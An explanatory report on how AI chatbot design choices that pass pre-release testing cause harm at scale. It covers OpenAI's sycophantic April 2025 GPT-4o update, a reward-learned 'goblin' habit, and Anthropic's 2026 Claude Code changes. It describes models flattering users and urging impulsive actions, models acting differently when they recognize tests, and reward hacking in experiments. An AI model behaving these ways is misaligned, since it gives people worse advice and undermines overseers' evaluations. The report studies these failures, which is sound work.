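# How design choices that pass testing can cause harm when AI systems are widely deployed

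## What does it mean for a design choice to pass testing and do harm at scale?

Companies that build AI chatbots regularly make design decisions, which are choices that shape what a system does or how people use it. These range from the training method to smaller choices, such as a change to a score used in training, a sentence of standing instructions, a default setting, or a new button. Developers test such changes before release, but some have passed the tests and then done harm once millions of people had the product. People often call these failures harmful "only at scale", a phrase that covers several different things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot reaches its users and what developers check along the way.

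### How a chatbot reaches its users

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one partly at random. This randomness matters for testing because the same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on another.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ChatGPT developer's account of a faulty update, describes how the company trains its models. Staff start with a base model already trained on a large body of text, then train it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct,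 helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The company has to decide how much each signal counts, and giving one more weight reduces the influence of the others.

Training continues after launch. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often test many minor adjustments separately, merge them into one model and evaluate the result. An adjustment that looked good alone therefore reaches users combined with others.

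Several other layers lie between the model and the user. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The next layer is the product settings, and the most influential are usually the defaults, which apply unless the user changes them. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes how the company lowered the default for how long its programming assistant reasons before answering. Anthropic then added start-up notices and a selector to show people that they could change the setting, but most users stayed on the default. The servers are the last layer. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations, so a fault in one can worsen answers for some users while others notice nothing. A change to the prompt, the defaults or the servers can alter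 what people read without any change to the model.

### What developers check before release

OpenAI's 2025 account lists four kinds of check. In an offline evaluation, staff run a fixed set of prompts on a model before release, and its answers are scored. OpenAI has sets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, among other things. These tests are easy to repeat and allow a clean comparison between two versions of a model, but they cover only what their writers thought to ask. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.

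Expert testing is less formal. Employees who know how the model should behave talk to it at length and report whether anything seems wrong. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". An experienced tester can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for, but the result is a judgement rather than a number, which makes it awkward to weigh against good test scores.

Safety evaluations can stop a launch. In 2025, OpenAI focused the evaluations that could do so mostly on harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, and it also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It tested for false statements and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most capable models, the company adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses.

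The fourth check is a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. It is the only one of the four checks in which ordinary users try the new version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure whether people like the new version during the days of the test, which can differ from whether it is good for them.

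Changes to servers go through similar tests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) mentions benchmarks (standardised offline evaluations), safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and release to small "canary" groups of users, who receive a change first.

Testing has become more elaborate since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports tests built from difficult real conversations, automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the basic difficulty remains. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings that cannot account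 for real-world dynamics. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, identifies more specific problems: test suites may be too narrow, test designers pick prompts for being hard rather than typical, and models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Rates and counts

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A developer who tests it on 10,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous answers. If the chatbot then holds 1 billion conversations after release, it will give about 10,000 dangerous answers, even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

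A rate of 1 in 100,000 is low even by the standards of the largest published efforts. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations across four releases. They set a threshold in advance of about 3 in 100,000 for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour, so the hypothetical failure would have fallen below it.

The count can also rise when people use the system more, even if the rate and the number of users stay the same. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

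Most published failure rates from safety tests can't be multiplied by the number of real conversations to predict how often a problem will occur. OpenAI built its hardest Astra tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model might fail 5% of such a test and almost never fail in ordinary use. A forecast needs prevalence, which is the share of real users, conversations or answers in which the problem occurs. The figure can vary greatly depending on which of these is counted. One of the server faults that Anthropic described in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour and a far smaller share at most other times, yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

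A large number of failures also doesn't prove that a design decision was bad. If the previous version of the hypothetical chatbot had failed in 0.8 of every 100,000 conversations, it would have given 8,000 dangerous answers over the same billion conversations, and the new design would be responsible for the additional 2,000. The harm a design decision causes is the difference between the new and old failure rates, multiplied by the number of conversations. Public accounts of failures seldom include the previous version's rate.

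### Three meanings of "harmful only at scale"

Well-tested design decisions are only one of many sources of harm from AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts recorded incidents into six mechanisms, from deliberate misuse to failures of human oversight. It links 89 of a random sample of 200 incidents to errors, malfunctions or bias in the system itself. For changes that pass their tests, it is more useful to ask where the failure was during testing.

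The failure may have been present during testing but too rare to see, as in the invented example. Often a failure that is rare overall is almost certain in unusual circumstances. A bug that Anthropic described in 2026 affected only programming sessions left idle for more than an hour, but it then recurred at every turn in those sessions. Testers can find such failures by trying more conversations, drawing conversations from real use, or guessing the right circumstances and testing those directly. Williams and colleagues divide this task into getting a sample large enough to contain the failure and running an audit sensitive enough to recognise it.

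The failure may also have been common but unmeasured. When OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Scoring ten times as many conversations on the same questions would have given the same good result with more confidence. The remedy is a new measure, or more willingness to act on the unease of expert testers. The first hundred users get the same bad answers as everyone after them, so scale doesn't cause this kind of harm, but it multiplies the damage and makes it more likely that somebody notices.

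In the remaining cases, the harm arose only once many people or institutions used the system. Hoffmann gives the example of an acoustic gunshot detector that Chicago's police began using in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. Officers were then slower to reach emergency callers and less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. Each alert might have been accurate and worth answering, but the delays came from the total number of alerts, so a trial on a few streets might not have shown them. Language models can cause similar problems when many organisations rely on the same one, which is known as monoculture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely shared model can spread to every application built on it, so hospitals, banks and schools might all fail at the same time. Testing the model alone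 would not reveal how many institutions depend on it. That requires studying whole groups and markets, or assessing each setting before the system is deployed there, as Hoffmann recommends.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Rao and colleagues relay a question from the literature on incident reporting about how a reporting system should handle harm that falls on thousands of people but may be invisible in any one of them. A chatbot that made each user very slightly more isolated would cause this kind of harm. Wide use would not have created the effect, which would be present from the first user, but detecting it would take both a new measure and a very large sample.

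The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of harm does not work for the others. A developer that responds to every incident by adding test prompts will get better at finding rare failures but remain exposed to the other kinds of harm.

### What a convincing case needs

Many complaints about AI products involve a small change with large effects, but not all of them hold up. A case is convincing if the choice was small, the developer tested it and the results looked acceptable, harm appeared after wide release, and good evidence links the harm to the choice.

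"Small" has to describe how a change looked beforehand, because no harmful change would count as small if judged by its effects. Better signs are that the change took little work or that the developer saw no need to announce it. OpenAI expected a 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but concluded from the experience that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

Requiring that a design choice passed testing excludes cases of plain carelessness, because a failure at a company that skipped its tests doesn't show what tests can miss. Evidence about whether a company tested comes mostly from postmortems, in which developers explain what went wrong and why. A company has an interest in appearing diligent, so its account is more credible where it admits gaps in its tests or warnings it overrode.

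It is hard to tell when a harm began. Complaints after a release are evidence, but a popular product draws complaints all the time, and in both 2025 and 2026 Anthropic found early reports of real faults hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Harms also differ in severity. A chatbot that encourages someone in a crisis to act on impulse does more serious harm than a programming assistant that wastes its users' time and money by writing worse code for a month.

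Tracing the harm to the design choice is the hardest condition to meet. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour. Here, that behaviour must also be traced to a particular design decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this is difficult because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deploying firms and users.

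The best evidence that a change caused a problem comes from undoing only that change and seeing whether the problem goes away. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it removed lines from a system prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Returning a whole model to an earlier version is weaker evidence, though stronger than timing alone, because it implicates the update without showing which of the merged changes caused the problem. OpenAI's early assessment in 2025 was only that each of several changes may have contributed.

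These conditions favour failures that are sudden, visible and reversible. Incident databases have a similar bias. Hoffmann notes that hers depends on journalism and misses harms that do not occur as separate events, such as the effect on education of relying too much on AI. Students who rely on chatbots could gradually lose skills with no clear start date, no single product responsible and no earlier version to restore.

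## How did small changes in training rewards alter ChatGPT for everyone?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished the release on Friday and started to withdraw the update the following Monday. It then explained in unusual detail how it had trained and checked the new version. A year later, the company published a similar account of a less serious problem, a series of models that kept mentioning goblins. In both cases, the models picked up a habit that nobody had meant to teach them, largely because of the reward signals used in training.

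### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI wanted the update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The planned improvements concerned user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions from slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The version OpenAI eventually released was called HH internally.

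One change in HH was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

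The company has not said how much weight each signal carried, but an invented example shows how two changes that each look harmless can together lead training to favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user ratings scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives user ratings a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.75 overall and the flattering one 0.675, so training still favours honesty. If a second change gives user ratings another quarter, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. Engineers who tested either change alone would have missed the problem, because the flattering answer scores higher only when user ratings carry more than 40% of the weight.

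OpenAI's explanation remains tentative and does not single out one change. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler conclusion from the internal review, that staff had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal and comparing the two versions, which would settle the question.

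### What each check showed

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Sycophancy was a well-known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

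The safety evaluations did not catch the problem either, because they focused mainly on malicious users, and flattery typically harms well-meaning users with bad ideas.

Four employees told The New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. A sycophantic model is likely to do well on both measures, so HH's sycophancy may have looked like an improvement in the test results.

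The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some told colleagues that the model "felt" slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never made it into the formal test results, but the newspaper's account makes missing the warning considerably harder to excuse.

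The model had scored well and users in the A/B test had liked it, but some experts were uneasy. OpenAI chose to launch it because of the users' positive reactions.

### The weekend and the rollback

On 25 April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

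Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the quickest remedy because it required no retraining. OpenAI says the change was meant to reduce much of the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The release had taken about a day to reach all users, which left little time to stop it halfway.

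The rollback made ChatGPT less sycophantic but did not eliminate the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to give up.

### A failure of testing or of judgement?

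Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, said OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. On this view, the checks worked well enough because the testers noticed the odd behaviour, but managers went ahead with the release anyway.

A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Some employees had worried about emotional dependence as early as 2020, when people were falling in love with characters on Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told The New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking about engagement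 in general, however, so her remark is not evidence that anyone predicted how HH would behave.

OpenAI concedes much of the objection, calling the launch "the wrong call" and accepting responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. But it also blames its tests, saying that the offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that the A/B test lacked the right signals. A vague feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against good test results. How much weight it deserved depends on how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, which neither account reports.

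The missing test and the bad decision were probably parts of the same failure. Without a sycophancy score, the case against HH rested on testers' impressions. But the company knew it had no such score, so good results on other tests should not have reassured anyone about sycophancy. Those impressions were the only evidence about sycophancy, and they were right.

A better test might not have made the decision easy either. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy but asked what the results would have been. If GG was already sycophantic, a test comparing HH with GG would have had to distinguish a very sycophantic model from a fairly sycophantic one, and someone would still have had to decide how large a difference was too large.

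In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

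These promises address the process, and some are hard to verify from outside. Experts told Fortune (2025) that they doubted there was an easy fix, since fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes in how companies develop and train models. The commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

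### What sycophantic answers do to people

Researchers have since tested whether sycophantic answers change what people think and do. In the best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. Across several sets of prompts, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the poster in all 2,000, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

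The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the comparison group. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not protect them from these effects.

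Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. OpenAI saw similar results when it tested HH. A sycophantic model can look better on preference and return visits while giving people worse advice.

An important weakness of the study is that it compared the flattering chatbot only with one that disapproved of the user's actions, not with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than flattery making them less so. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that participants often read neutral replies as approval.

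Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blame differs from willingness to apologise, so this result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues outright, but it suggests that their figures overstate the effect of ordinary flattery compared with a balanced answer.

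Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, lasting three weeks. They assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and asked those with a chatbot to discuss personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

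The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had classified this measure as exploratory in advance. The average drop of 0.19 points could also mean either that nearly everyone felt slightly less satisfied or that a few people felt much worse. The second would be more serious for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot.

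The main counter-evidence comes from economics. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and some used no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together after using it, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who used no chatbot. If the chatbot had entrenched their views, they would have ended up further apart.

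Most experts had expected the opposite. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that AI advice would push people apart. The advice probably helped because even a flattering chatbot supplies useful facts and some counterarguments, and users partly discount the flattery. Extra sycophancy weakened the benefit, but the advice still did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Users also rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. That fits the reaction to HH, which had won its A/B test but irritated many people within days of its general release.

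These results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. Someone deciding how to invest can benefit from information even if it comes with compliments. Someone in a quarrel may instead need to hear the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic replies were less likely to mention. The results also depend on the comparison, because a sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a frank one and still better than no advice.

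Evidence from other subjects is also mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) covers three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the results as showing that standard models did not change people's political attitudes, but that models made deliberately sycophantic or confrontational sometimes did. They also cite an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), in which people had to discover a hidden rule, as evidence that chatbots may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes.

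### How much harm did this update do?

Nobody has published a figure for the harm caused by HH. There is good evidence that the update made the model's behaviour worse, because the change came soon after the release and OpenAI both confirmed it and judged the restored version more balanced. There were also alarming individual reports, such as Sjadler's account of the model encouraging grand delusions and self-harm. But OpenAI has not said how many people received such answers, how many acted on them, or how often GG would have given the same ones. Without that last figure, nobody can work out how much harm the update added.

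Everyone had HH for roughly three days before the rollback began, and the new system prompt was in place during the last of them. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation was enough to shift people's stated intentions, so even this short exposure may well have left many users briefly surer of themselves than they should have been. Changes in how people feel about friends and family probably take longer. Rare but severe harm can also happen in a single conversation, such as when a person in a crisis acts on a reckless suggestion, but average results from experiments on low-stakes topics can't show whether HH caused any.

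Public discussion often merges this episode with wider accusations against GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went to hospital. The reporters do not attribute these cases to HH, and some of the trouble clearly began before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders were receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT had revealed the mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March.

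*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. That was almost a year before HH, so HH cannot have started the rise. The timing does not prove that GPT-4o caused it either, because forum posts are a poor sample of users and OpenAI released other features in the same period. Attachment to GPT-4o also caused trouble when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. In the week after the release, at least 30.5% of the forum's complaints about the new model involved emotional engagement.

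OpenAI counted it in HH's favour that more users came back each day, but a study it ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives another reason to doubt that this was clearly good. The study followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply use ChatGPT more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

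### How goblins escaped from one personality

OpenAI let users choose among personalities, as it had promised after the rollback, and one option was called Nerdy. In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI trained the model in this style using a reward signal that scored how well answers fit the personality. No one noticed that the signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures.

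The first clear signs appeared in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither word was common enough to seem alarming. Mentions of creatures increased further with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and staff investigated again.

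This time they broke the figures down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained only 33.3% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

To find the cause, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the remaining third, which came from conversations where that reward had never applied.

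OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, suppose training tripled the goblin rate in both settings, from 20 to 60 per 1,000 Nerdy answers and from 0.25 to 0.75 per 1,000 others. Goblins would still seem almost absent from the other answers. But with ChatGPT's actual mix of settings, in which about 2.5% of answers are Nerdy, a million answers would contain 1,500 goblins from Nerdy and about 730 from everywhere else. About a third of the goblins would appear outside Nerdy because nearly all answers come from there.

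OpenAI thinks that the reuse of training material then reinforced the habit:

1. Staff reward playful answers given under the Nerdy prompt.
2. Some of the best-scoring answers happen to mention goblins, so training makes goblins more likely along with playfulness.
3. The model mentions them more often in the practice answers that it writes during training.
4. Staff use answers written by the model as examples for supervised fine-tuning, a form of training in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
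5. A model trained on these examples mentions goblins still more readily, and its answers can end up in the next set of examples.

GPT-5.5 is evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy option. The model never had that option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

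As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was visible in code OpenAI had posted publicly. Like the emergency change to the system prompt in April 2025, the instruction suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model had learned.

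ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did almost no harm, though some users found them annoying and others found them charming. The case is good evidence that a reward can change behaviour outside the setting where developers apply it, but it does not show how often this happens with dangerous behaviour or how much damage would follow. The habit was also unusually easy to trace, because anyone can count how often a word appears, but OpenAI still needed several months and another noticeable increase to find the cause. If the Nerdy reward had favoured unwarranted reassurance instead, no simple word search would have found it.

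### When a habit spreads and when it stays put

OpenAI's evidence comes from watching its own models during training, where many things change at once. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a more controlled test on two small open models. They trained copies to mention goblins under one system prompt and checked how often the word appeared under others. They did the same for sycophancy, shorter reasoning and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. They trained one model for each combination of 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two base models, for a total of 120.

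The prompt used in training strongly affected how far the habit spread. When the researchers trained the larger model under the bland instruction "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts. Training under a distinctive prompt for a playful mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, mostly confined the habit to that prompt, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points lower under other prompts.

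Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. When a habit is trained under a prompt that already puts the model close to this default, the training changes the shared character and the habit spreads to other prompts. They estimated this closeness from the model's internal activity before training, and it predicted the spread fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models. They present the estimate as a guide to which training prompts will cause more spread than others, and do not claim that it can forecast how far a particular habit will spread.

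A prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should therefore have contained the goblin habit fairly well, and the order of training may explain why it did not. When the researchers first taught a model about goblins with no system prompt and then trained it under specific prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Something similar would have happened at OpenAI if staff reused goblin-filled answers as general examples, without the Nerdy prompt attached. OpenAI does not say in its account whether they did.

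One result connects the two OpenAI cases. After goblin training with no system prompt, sycophancy that the researchers had taught under a specific prompt also spread more widely, and the gap between sycophancy under that prompt and elsewhere fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Training a harmless habit can apparently help a worse one spread beyond the prompt where it was taught. The result comes from small models that learned mostly by imitating examples, so it may not hold for a system like ChatGPT, which also learns from rewards.

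The same researchers tested a way to keep habits learned under one prompt from spreading to others. During training, they penalized the model when its answers under its default prompt drifted from the original model's. In the larger model, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%. In a separate programming experiment that used rewards, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% and preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

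This method does not require developers to know which habit to look for, so it might have kept goblins out of ordinary ChatGPT conversations before anyone thought to count them. It would have been less useful in April 2025, because OpenAI was changing the default personality on purpose and the penalty would have preserved GG, a version that was already too sycophantic.

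## How did changes to defaults, prompts and servers slip past the tests?

A developer can also make a chatbot worse without retraining the model. Anthropic did this three times in March and April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code works through a task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running other programs. Engineers call each of these actions a tool call. All three changes were to the software around the model, which determines what instructions the model receives, how much of its earlier work it can see and how long it reasons.

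Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like signs of a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its staff could not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in their evaluations.

### A lower default for reasoning

When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Longer reasoning generally improves answers, but it takes time and uses more tokens, the pieces of text AI companies count to measure usage. For some users, Claude occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so the company made it the default on 4 March.

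Staff therefore knew they were giving up some quality. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users. He said a dialog had announced the change and let people opt out. One user replied that they had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

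An average can hide this kind of loss. Suppose nine in ten tasks are routine and succeed equally often at either setting, while the success rate on the remaining, harder tasks falls by 20 percentage points. The overall rate falls by only 2 points, which might seem acceptable in exchange for speed, but someone who does only hard tasks sees their success rate fall by 20.

Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible, perhaps because they were content with it or because they never thought about it. Those who complained said they would rather start with more intelligence and turn it down for simple tasks, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

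The lower default can't explain every complaint. One user calculated that Claude's reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by late February, before the default changed. In his reply to that user, Cherny mentioned a change on 9 February that let the model set how long it reasoned. He also thought the analysis was probably distorted, because a new setting had removed the reasoning from the transcripts saved on users' computers. Anthropic's postmortem did not list the 9 February change among the causes.

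### A saving that kept repeating

Claude normally sees its earlier reasoning at every turn, so it knows why it made previous edits. To avoid reprocessing a long conversation each time, Anthropic caches a processed copy and deletes it after a period of inactivity. Someone who returns after an hour must therefore wait for the servers to reprocess the whole conversation, which also uses more of their allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case, described by Cherny, in which the conversation was 900,000 tokens long.

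On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save tokens and make these returns faster by deleting old reasoning once, when the user resumed. A bug made the program delete reasoning at every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it was doing things, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a tool call, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless for these requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits unexpectedly fast.

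The code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of its parts and of the whole program, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

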